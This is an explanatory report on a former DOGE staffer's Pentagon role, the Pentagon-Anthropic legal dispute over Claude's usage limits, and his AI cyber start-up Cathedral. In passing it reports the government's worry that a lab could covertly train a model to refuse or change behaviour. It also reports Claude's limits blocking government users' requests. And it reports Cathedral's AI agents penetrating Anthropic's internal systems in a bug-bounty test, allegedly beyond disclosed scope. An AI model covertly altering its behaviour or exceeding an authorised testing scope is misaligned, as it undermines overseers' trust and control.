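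A conviction would therefore have been far from certain, despite Fox's confidence. It is much clearer that Kliger should have stepped aside. The people responsible for interpreting the rules had told him to, and somebody else could have sent the notices. Delaney Marsco of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, argued that raising the question of a violation was "just as bad" as an actual violation because it damages public trust. That goes too far, since only an actual violation is a crime, but the damage to trust does explain why agencies tell employees to stay out of doubtful cases.

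### What courts, investigators and Congress have done

The layoffs Kliger worked on never took effect. On 28 April 2025 the appeals court restored the block, and the bureau withdrew the notices. Kliger left the bureau on 7 May, the day before the White House's deadline for him to sell his shares. The email announcing his exit gave the reason as "detail ended", according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Employee Who Screamed for CFPB Job Cuts Leaves Agency* (2025). It is still not publicly known whether he sold any shares.

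The lawsuit continued without him. In March 2026 the administration proposed instead to cut about two-thirds of the staff. On 19 June the appeals court sent the case back to the district judge but refused to let the cuts begin (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). The case is about how far the administration may dismantle an agency that Congress created, and no judge appears to have ruled on Kliger's investments.

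In a letter dated 8 May 2025, ten watchdog and consumer groups, including Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight, asked the bureau's acting inspector general to investigate. Later that month, three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Jack Reed, wrote to the attorney general, the Office of Government Ethics and three inspectors general. They asked whether DOGE aides had sold their conflicting investments and what work those aides had done. The Justice Department declined to comment, and the ethics office told ProPublica it does not discuss situations at specific agencies. No inspector general appears to have published findings about Kliger.

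Briffault had predicted that nothing would come of it, because the Justice Department under Trump had "greatly deprioritized" public corruption. Prosecutions under section 208 are rare in any case. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, by TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement, shows two in fiscal year 2026. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so a later administration could open a case about the layoffs until April 2030, unless Trump pardons Kliger first.

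### Clearing him for the Pentagon

A conflict of interest depends on an official's job as well as his shares, so the Pentagon's ethics officials could not just adopt the decisions OPM or the bureau had made. Berkshire Hathaway and Solana had little to do with Kliger's new duties. Databricks, which had drawn little attention at the bureau, became the most serious problem among his holdings.

A chief data officer influences whether the department buys data software from Databricks or from a rival. In January 2025 Kliger had between $1 million and $5 million of Databricks stock, which exceeds every limit for small holdings. He also had options to buy 639 shares, then worth $59,107, for $46,956, a paper profit of about $12,000. He promised not to use the options while in government, but he still had a conflict because he would gain from any rise in the share price.

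His leave from Databricks raised a separate problem, because section 208 treated the company's financial interests as his own as long as he remained its employee, even if he sold every share. In March 2026, Edwards called him a former member of Databricks' technical staff, which is weak evidence that he had resigned by then.

If he still held the stock when he became chief data officer, he would have had to recuse himself from much of the job, including any contract Databricks was bidding for and any where a rival's win would directly take business from it. The data decrees might also have been a problem, since two of them restrict how suppliers may store and connect the department's data. A decision on how to apply those two to data companies could easily count as a matter affecting an identifiable class.

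A waiver would have been hard to justify, because an official would have had to certify that a stake of at least $1 million was not substantial. A sale was therefore the only remedy that fitted the post. Databricks was privately held when Kliger filed his disclosure, which made its shares harder to sell than Apple's, but a sale was possible. His own notes mention a 2021 tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees can cash in some of their stock.

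Kliger had owned at least $100,000 of shares in Alphabet. Its subsidiary Google supplies a model to GenAI.mil, so decisions about which models to offer there, and on what terms, could affect the value of those shares. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could also have affected it, because Alphabet both competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. Microsoft, another of his larger holdings, is a major investor in OpenAI. None of this shows that he had a conflict in March 2026, because he may have sold all three stocks during the previous year.

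The Pentagon does not appear to have published any ethics agreement, recusal or waiver for Kliger. Emil Michael had to sign an ethics agreement because his post required Senate confirmation. That agreement, which is public through the Office of Government Ethics, sets out his stakes in companies and commits him to certify compliance within 90 days of confirmation. The chief data officer does not need Senate confirmation, so the lack of a published agreement for Kliger is not suspicious. The lack of a known recusal also proves little, because he could have recused himself orally.

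No disclosure from his time at the Pentagon has surfaced. This may also have an innocent explanation, since an official who moves directly between two jobs that require public reports need not file a new one on arrival. If his Pentagon job required public reports, he had to file a final one within 30 days of leaving. He would also have had to report most share sales above $1,000 within 45 days of the sale, starting while he was at OPM. Anyone can request these reports from the agencies that hold them, and they should show whether he sold the Tesla shares before the layoffs and the Databricks stock before he took charge of the Pentagon's data.

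## Kliger's weeks in office and the dispute with Anthropic

Kliger became the Pentagon's chief data officer on 6 March 2026 and reportedly left in April, so he held the job for at most eight weeks. Several people told Jeans that Kliger was involved in the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic, but Jeans does not describe what he did. The Pentagon's announcement and Kliger's official biography list his tasks but no results, so they do not show that he enforced a data decree or sped up a pace-setting project.

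The dispute with Anthropic is much better documented, because two courts have ruled on it and the Pentagon had to produce internal papers. Other officials signed the main decisions, nearly all of them in the ten days before Kliger's appointment.

### The talks over Claude

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office, where Kliger would later work, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

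That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform Kliger helped launch. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. As an example of lethal autonomous warfare, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes Claude identifying a military target, deciding that the conditions for an attack are met and launching the weapon on its own.

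Emil Michael, who ran the directorate that later announced Kliger's appointment, exchanged draft clauses by email with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from 4 December to 4 March. Lin found the private talks consistently respectful. But on 9 January, in the same strategy that created the pace-setting projects, Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Michael had much less room to compromise after that. Amodei also made his case publicly, in a long January essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons and in a February interview with *The New York Times*.

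When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

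Lin later treated the second threat as evidence against the first, since the government would have been calling Anthropic both essential to national security and a danger to it. This slightly overstates the conflict, because a product can be vital even when its maker is untrustworthy. But it is hard to see why anyone who feared sabotage by Anthropic would force it to keep supplying the software.

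### The week before the appointment

Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company on X of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would stop a firm that sold boots to the Army from paying for Claude to help with its accounts.

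Some agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management, where Kliger had worked until December, blocked Claude the same day. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it.

Michael later wrote a four-page memo, dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. Reuters dates the formal designation to 5 March. The chief information officer, not the chief data officer, ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's ruling, dates it to 6 March.

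In a memo dated 2 March, Michael described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Under Pentagon rules, the under secretary for intelligence provides the risk assessment for such a designation, but Michael provided this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He later explained that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but as far as Lin could tell, nobody had changed the rule to match.

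### The Pentagon's argument

Elected leaders and the officers under them, not software companies, answer for what the military does. The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to use its terms of service to forbid something Congress has made legal. Michael stated in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. The concern is that a commander under missile attack may not have time to make that call.

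The argument also concerns the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles the company wrote, and nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. A company that objects to some military uses could therefore train the next version to refuse them, perhaps without telling the customer. Government lawyers warned that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter" a model's behaviour in advance to reflect its own moral judgements. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

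This argument does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. If anything, it is stronger if the company sincerely believes in its limits, because it then has a reason to build them in. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, stated the government's position in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, writing that the military needs "full access to Anthropic's models" if it is going to build them into sensitive systems.

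### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic set its limit on autonomous weapons according to what Claude can do reliably. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's training and testing did not support using Claude to kill without human control, given how grave a mistake would be. In his emails he said the limits reflected knowledge of how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and denied that he was second-guessing the military's expertise. A manufacturer that knows how its product fails has good reason to say so, even when the use is legal.

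The limit on surveillance rests on a different argument, that the law has fallen behind. Anthropic believed that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". A government agent can lawfully read one person's public posts, but few legislators have considered what happens when a model reads everyone's and compiles a file on each person. "All lawful uses" is a weak safeguard if the law was written when compiling such files would have taken too many people.

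Anthropic also pointed out that it had little control over Claude once the Pentagon was running it. It cannot see the military's prompts, change a deployed model or shut one down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government did not dispute those technical facts, so the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle can be set aside. The worry about hidden training is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, which would include OpenAI's, so the only remaining difference was how far it trusted Anthropic.

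Both sides had a reasonable position on the contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. The lawsuits are about everything the government did beyond choosing another supplier.

### Two lawsuits under two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts. One case went to Lin's court in California and the other to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The laws look similar but have important differences in wording.

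| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | The same kinds of harm, plus extracting data or "otherwise" manipulating an IT product |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute itself | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
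| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled first, on 26 March, temporarily blocking Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the designation under section 3252. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

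The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, denied Anthropic a stay on 8 April, leaving the exclusion under section 4713 in force while the case continued. It put the case on a fast track without deciding who was right. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of lawsuits, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. Blanche welcomed the decision as a "resounding victory for military readiness" but wrongly called it a "stay".

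### Why the courts disagreed

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, after a 30 July hearing that Parloff (2026) followed live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. She ruled against the government, finding that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and the Fifth by giving it no fair chance to respond beforehand.

The best evidence on the first point came from the Pentagon. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk from Anthropic increased when the company used the talks for "public relations" and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A company's interviews have no bearing on whether its software is safe. The government answered that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused without publicity. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while the Pentagon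 praised its work and raised no supply-chain concern.

She also ruled that section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because Congress wrote that law in 2010 to deal with covert sabotage, not a supplier's open dispute over its contract. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that he had no legal authority for the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

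Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her final order permanently blocks the measures but still lets the Pentagon drop Claude.

Less than a month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

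The wording of the two laws partly explains the difference. Katsas did not have to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary", because section 4713 covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. He found the procedure sufficiently fair because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. Section 4713 allows this order in urgent cases, although Michael's friendly email of 4 March makes the urgency hard to believe.

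Katsas and Lin also disagreed over free speech, which the wording does not explain. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI. The ultimatum of 24 February supports Katsas, since Hegseth was demanding a signature. Michael's memo and the posts of 27 February support Lin. Both motives probably played a part. The contract term can explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to drop it too.

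The judges also disagreed about an episode in which an Anthropic executive had apparently asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation. Katsas thought a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would "perform as needed". Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. If the question was as mild as Lin's account suggests, it is weak grounds for treating a company as a potential saboteur, though an officer planning the next operation might reasonably have wanted a supplier that did not raise such questions.

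### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had still not decided whether to rehear the case on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, but it makes a rehearing realistic.

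As of the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin's order bars it from punishing contractors for unrelated business with Anthropic, and most of the agencies in the case from carrying out Trump's ban. The government could still get the order overturned on appeal.

It is less clear how far the Pentagon has removed Claude. Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not ended. The lawyers are the better source because they were speaking for the customer.

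Relations never broke down completely. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to defend computer systems with its new Mythos model, and gave government partners access. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using Mythos at about the same time. Amodei also held talks at the White House on 17 April that Anthropic described as productive.

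### Kliger's part in the legal fight

Anthropic sued three days after Kliger's appointment, so the first and most hurried stage of the litigation took place while he was in office. Michael submitted declarations on 17 and 24 March. Government lawyers answered Anthropic's emergency motion in Washington on 19 March and appealed against Lin's first order two weeks later.

Kliger cannot have taken part in the ultimatum, the ban on contractors or the designation as chief data officer, because all three came before 6 March. He may have been involved in an earlier role. He joined the Pentagon's DOGE team in December, when Michael and Amodei were discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil. Jeans's phrase "legal fight" is loose enough to include the end of those talks.

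Lin's account of the facts focuses on Hegseth and Michael and mentions two other senior Pentagon officials by title. It does not mention Kliger. This suggests he was not one of the main decision-makers, but it is only weak evidence against a smaller role, because judges rarely mention the staff who help to prepare a case.

Kliger may well have given technical help. The Pentagon needed to know where it was using Claude, what could replace it and what Anthropic could do to a model already running on military systems. The last question caused the government trouble. In his declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped the claim and wrote only about the risks of new versions. Anyone who knew how the Pentagon ran Claude could have caught the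 mistake. Jeans does not connect Kliger with either declaration, so he deserves no blame for the mistake or credit for the correction.

The dispute also made Kliger's job harder because Anthropic, one of the most important labs he was supposed to work with, was suing the Pentagon, though he could still work with the other labs.

### OpenAI and the smaller suppliers

The Pentagon reached its main agreement with another lab before Kliger took the job. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its deal hours after the government punished Anthropic on 27 February. Three days before that, Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

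OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to employees that leaked a few days later, Amodei called it "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about it as "straight up lies". He wrote the memo on the day OpenAI, a rival, took Anthropic's customer, so it is poor evidence of what the agreement contains. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

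That deal came a week before Kliger's appointment, so he could not have made it as chief data officer. If his office had a role in the Pentagon's turn to OpenAI, it was probably in putting the deal into practice through GenAI.mil, one of the projects he oversaw. The Pentagon was already adding ChatGPT to that platform.

Smaller companies gained too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that the break with Anthropic exposed how heavily the department depended on one AI supplier and forced it to look for more.

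EdgeRunner AI had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, then signed it within weeks of the dispute becoming public. Its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, said he could not prove a connection but had "a sneaky suspicion". In October 2025, Smack Technologies, a company of 19 people, had delivered the Marine Corps a prototype that shortens months of operational planning. Its co-founder, Andrew Markoff, said the military now wanted more demonstrations and faster progress. Both men have an interest in making demand sound strong, though EdgeRunner does have a signed contract.

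There is little reason to credit Kliger's office with these contracts. EdgeRunner's contract was already in the procurement system when he joined the Pentagon, and Smack won its contract in March 2025, when he was still moving between civilian agencies.

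## Departure, the start-up Cathedral and the rules for former officials

Kliger left the Pentagon in April 2026, and by May he was raising money for Cathedral, a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon. Federal law restricts what a former official may do for such a company, since he still knows the department's plans and the people who decide on its contracts. Some restrictions apply to everyone who has worked for the government. Others depend on pay or rank, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published either for Kliger.

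### An unannounced departure

The April date comes from a *Washington Post* investigation of 12 October, which Raw Story's *Musk’s swamp-drainers told to brace for reckoning* (2026) summarises. The exact day is not public. On 30 April the U.S. Department of War still had an online biography calling Kliger its chief data officer, so he may have left at the end of the month, or the department may have been slow to update its website. Either way, he held the post for 26 to 55 days.

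Official lists don't help narrow this down. On 4 August, the CDO Council's *Leadership & Members* still listed Kliger in the Department of War's seat, although it marked several other agencies' seats as vacant. The council's previous website was also slow to update. Nine days after Kliger's appointment, its *Council Members* page still listed Douglas Matty in the Pentagon's seat as Chief Digital and AI Officer, a post that Cameron Stanley had taken over in January.

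Neither Kliger nor the Pentagon appears to have given a reason for his departure. The timing suggests that he left to start Cathedral, but he has not confirmed this publicly.

The Pentagon has not publicly named a successor. On 23 September, CDAO's *Leadership* page listed nine people, none of them a chief data officer. Several had duties that overlapped with Kliger's. Elizabeth Chirico ran the War Data Platform, and three deputies covered warfighting, intelligence and enterprise, the areas the pace-setting projects fall into. One deputy, David Jin, had led the rollout of GenAI.mil, which is another reason to doubt that Kliger ran it. Kaydee James, the office's chief of staff and a former chief of staff of the US DOGE Service, also supported the pace-setting projects.

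The Pentagon could run the AI projects this way indefinitely, but by law it must designate one person to carry out the chief data officer's fourteen duties. Stanley may have taken them on himself. He was chief data officer for the under secretary for intelligence and security from 2022 to 2024, and the council's old list suggests that the Chief Digital and AI Officer used to hold the Pentagon's seat on the council.

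The uncertainty makes it harder for companies and military staff to know whom to approach. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon chief experience officer, made this complaint to Vincent about the missing name of the official in charge of the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and control. "Removing that information does the opposite" of building trust, he said.

### Four founders and $160 million

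Kliger founded Cathedral with former DOGE staff members Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein. Farritor had interned at Musk's rocket company SpaceX and oversaw cost-cutting at the General Services Administration. Elez had also worked at SpaceX before taking a job at the Treasury, which he briefly lost because of his racist posts.

Cathedral plans to sell the US government AI-driven cyber operations against adversaries such as China, two people with knowledge of it told Jeans. The plan covers both defensive work, such as finding and fixing weaknesses in one's own systems, and offensive work, or breaking into other people's. The company was also looking to buy a data centre or find a partner that could give it dedicated computing power.

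Cathedral could sell its defensive work to many companies, but it needs government contracts for its offensive work, because a private company that breaks into a foreign network without government authority would probably be committing a crime under US law. The limits on its founders' contacts with officials therefore matter more than they would for an ordinary software company.

Cathedral closed its $160 million funding round shortly before Jeans reported it in July. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital led the round, and each took a board seat. Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire, both Trump allies, hold those seats, according to Yildirim.

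The round valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion. If that figure includes the new money, the investors got about 11% of the company. Kliger's share is not public, but a 1% stake was worth $14 million on paper, nearly three times the maximum possible value of his Databricks stock in January 2025.

Cathedral was only a few months old and, as TNW noted in July, had no disclosed revenue or contracts. TNW attributed its high valuation to confidence in the founders' government relationships, which is probably part of the explanation. Andreessen Horowitz may also simply have thought highly of people from DOGE. In June it had also led an investment in Special, another company run by former DOGE staff, which hopes to bring DOGE's style of cost-cutting to private businesses, where contacts in Washington are much less useful. The market was growing too. In the month of Jeans's report, the White House launched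 Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for information about software weaknesses.

Cathedral had contracts with at least three federal agencies by 28 October, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), which does not name the agencies. The rules below would apply quite differently to a contract with the Pentagon than to one with, say, the Department of Energy, where Kliger is not known to have worked.

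The company became widely known that month through a security test of Anthropic, which was still fighting Kliger's former department in court. Anthropic has a bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers who report weaknesses. Cathedral's AI agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems that held business contacts and some basic user account records. Cathedral's draft report also listed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Yildirim reported that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of that activity before Cathedral reported it. Neither Yildirim nor Tangermann quotes a reply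 from Cathedral to the accusation.

### Looking for work while in office

Some rules on seeking a new job applied to Kliger before he left. The conflict-of-interest law covers a possible employer once job negotiations begin, and the executive branch's ethics rules apply earlier. Under those rules, an official is "seeking employment" once he approaches someone about a job or responds to an approach with anything but a refusal. From then on, he must stay out of particular matters that would affect that employer.

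Officials who file public financial reports must also notify their ethics office in writing within three business days of starting job negotiations. If a bidder contacts anyone working on a sizeable contract about a job, procurement law requires that person to report it and then either turn the job down or stop working on the contract.

These rules fit founders badly, because a founder talks to investors rather than a prospective employer. If Kliger had already owned part of Cathedral while he was chief data officer, his stake would have counted as a conflict of interest like any other shareholding. But an official who has only an idea for a company has no stake yet, and is free to think about it outside work.

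A separate impartiality rule covers people an official seeks to do business with, which would include investors. It usually matters only when the investor is a party to a matter the official is working on, or represents a party. Andreessen Horowitz was an early investor in Databricks, and both of Cathedral's lead investors have invested in OpenAI, which was supplying ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. An official who discussed funding with either firm while making decisions about OpenAI would have an obvious reason to please that firm, but the firm would not be a party to the OpenAI contract.

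No published evidence shows that Kliger had such discussions in office. He raised money at most two months after leaving, and possibly the day after, so he may have had them. But he could also have started after he left, because investors were competing hard for AI companies in 2026 and a founder with his contacts could have arranged meetings within a week.

### The permanent, two-year and one-year limits

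The main law on former officials is section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It restricts them from communicating with the government, or appearing before it, on someone else's behalf with the intent to influence it. A company counts as someone else even if the former official owns part of it. A violation carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful.

**The permanent limit** bars former officials from contacting any federal agency or court on behalf of a company about matters they worked on personally and substantially. It applies only if the matter involved specific parties at the time. The limit lasts as long as the matter does, and a new contract is normally a new matter.

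For Kliger, the rules apply most clearly to the dispute with Anthropic, because it has a specific party and he was reportedly involved. If his involvement was substantial, he can never use Cathedral's report to persuade an official, on Cathedral's behalf, to keep Anthropic's supply-chain designation in place. An unnamed official told *The Washington Post* that the report had caused alarm inside the government, but there is no public evidence that Kliger discussed it with anyone there.

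The two-year limit covers matters that involved specific parties and were pending under the official's responsibility during his last year of service, even if he never worked on them. If someone who reported to Kliger was managing a supplier's contract for a pace-setting project, he may not contact the government about that contract on behalf of another company until April 2028. The limit applies only if he knew, or had good reason to know, that the matter was under him.

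Both limits apply regardless of rank or pay, but the two-year limit has little effect on a junior employee with no authority over other people's work.

**The one-year limit** depends on pay. It covers "senior" employees, including anyone whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. In 2026 that was about $197,000. Extra pay for living in an expensive city does not count, so nobody on the General Schedule, the ordinary civil service pay scale, reaches the threshold. A member of the Senior Executive Service or a highly paid outside expert might. For a year after leaving, a senior employee may not contact his old department to seek official action on any matter, even one that arose after he left.

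The Pentagon's chief data officer is the kind of official Congress meant the rule to cover, but Kliger's pay could be above or below the pay threshold. His short time in the post does not exempt him, because the exemption for people who served fewer than 60 days in their last year covers only "special government employees", who are part-time or temporary advisers. Kliger had been a permanent employee at OPM since February 2025.

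The one-year limit does not apply across the whole Pentagon, because the Office of Government Ethics treats the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and several defence agencies, including the National Security Agency, as separate from the rest of the department. Someone who worked in the secretary's central organisation, as Kliger did, may therefore contact them straight away, and they are some of the department's best customers for a cyber company.

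The limit also extends to any other agency where a senior employee worked during the year before he left, and a person on loan counts as an employee of both agencies. Kliger was at the consumer bureau until 7 May 2025 and at OPM until December 2025. If he was senior, the limit covered both agencies, as well as the Pentagon, until April 2027.

Section 207 does not stop a former official from helping behind the scenes. He can tell colleagues whom to call, what to offer and which objections to expect, as long as he does not make the call himself or have them pass on a message as coming from him. An executive order from Biden required his political appointees to sign a pledge that partly closed this gap for senior people and extended their one-year limit to two years. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The pledge would have covered Kliger only if he had been a political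 appointee, and the law forbids chief data officers from being political appointees.

### Section 1045 and the 2020 instruction

Congress went further for the Pentagon in section 1045 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018. The section bars former generals, admirals and civilians of equivalent rank from "lobbying activities" on Pentagon business. The ban lasts two years for three- and four-star ranks and one year for one- and two-star ranks. It does not apply to anyone below that.

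Lobbying activities include background work as well as contacts, so they cover a former official's research or planning for a meeting in which a colleague will lobby. Section 1045 also makes no exception for the Army, the Navy or the National Security Agency.

In other respects section 1045 is weaker than section 207. It covers contacts with political appointees, generals, admirals, White House staff and similar figures, but not with the career civil servants who run many programmes and sign most contracts. It also exempts responses to a public notice if they go to the official named in the notice, which allows a company to respond to an advertised contract. It contains no penalty of its own.

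The Pentagon issued an instruction in 2020 that implements section 1045 and specifies which civilian jobs match which military ranks. According to Raw Story, the instruction "bars senior employees from seeking government contracts for up to two years after ...". That summary simplifies the statute, which restricts lobbying for contracts but lets a former official's company bid for them.

| Rule | What it restricts | How long | Does it depend on rank or pay? |
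|---|---|---|---|
| Job-seeking rules | Official work that affects a possible employer | While in office | No, but only officials who file public financial reports must give notice of negotiations |
| Section 207, matters he worked on | Contacting any federal agency or court about them | Permanently | No |
| Section 207, matters under his responsibility | Contacting any federal agency or court about them | Two years | No |
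| Section 207, former department | Contacting it to seek official action on anything | One year | Yes, mainly on pay |
| Section 1045 and the 2020 instruction | Lobbying senior officials on Pentagon business, including the preparation | One or two years | Yes, on rank |

### What Kliger could do in month two and month fourteen

The answers below assume that Kliger's pay made him senior under section 207 and that his job ranked with a one- or two-star general's. Both assumptions are plausible for a department-wide post, but not certain.

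| Activity | Month two (May or June 2026) | Month fourteen (May or June 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money from private investors | Allowed | Allowed |
| Advise colleagues behind the scenes | Allowed, except to prepare for lobbying senior officials on Pentagon business | Allowed |
| Contact the Pentagon for Cathedral | Mostly forbidden | Allowed, except on matters he worked on or was responsible for |
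| Bid for a Pentagon contract | Cathedral may bid, but someone else should submit and present the bid | Kliger may submit and present it himself, with the same exceptions |

Suppose in June 2026 Stanley's office requests proposals for AI agents to search the Pentagon's networks for weaknesses. Kliger may help write Cathedral's proposal and set the price. Farritor, whose known DOGE work was mostly outside the Pentagon, can sign the proposal and send it to the contracting officer. The restrictions apply to each person separately, so one founder's cooling-off period does not bind the other three.

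Kliger may not phone Stanley to recommend the proposal. He also may not sit silently in the sales meeting if he is there to impress his former colleagues, because the rules cover appearances as well as communications. He may provide purely technical information under procedures that the department accepts, though an engineer explaining how well his product works can easily slip into selling it.

By June 2027 he would be allowed to make the phone call, because the contract is new and he never worked on it as an official. If Cathedral instead wanted to take over a supplier's contract for Agent Network that was already running under his oversight in April 2026, he would have to leave all contact about it to others until April 2028, or permanently if he had worked on it himself.

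These answers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the Pentagon treated his job as equal in rank to a three-star general's, the ban on lobbying would also last until April 2028. If his pay and rank were both below the thresholds, he could have phoned Stanley about the new contract the day after he left. In early December 2026 he was in his eighth or ninth month out of office, so any one-year limits still applied.

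The Pentagon's ethics lawyers have probably already worked out how the rules apply to Kliger. Departing officials can ask for written advice on what they may do, and some who handled large contracts must get it before accepting pay from a defence contractor. No such advice to Kliger appears to be public.

### Hauser, Eisen and the founders' defence

Kliger is one of roughly two dozen former DOGE staff who have become founders, executives or large shareholders in start-ups that want government contracts or approvals, according to the *Post*'s analysis, as reported by Raw Story. Companies they founded or backed have raised at least half a billion dollars, and Cathedral's round could be almost a third of that. At least six of the former staff have registered on the government's contracting website.

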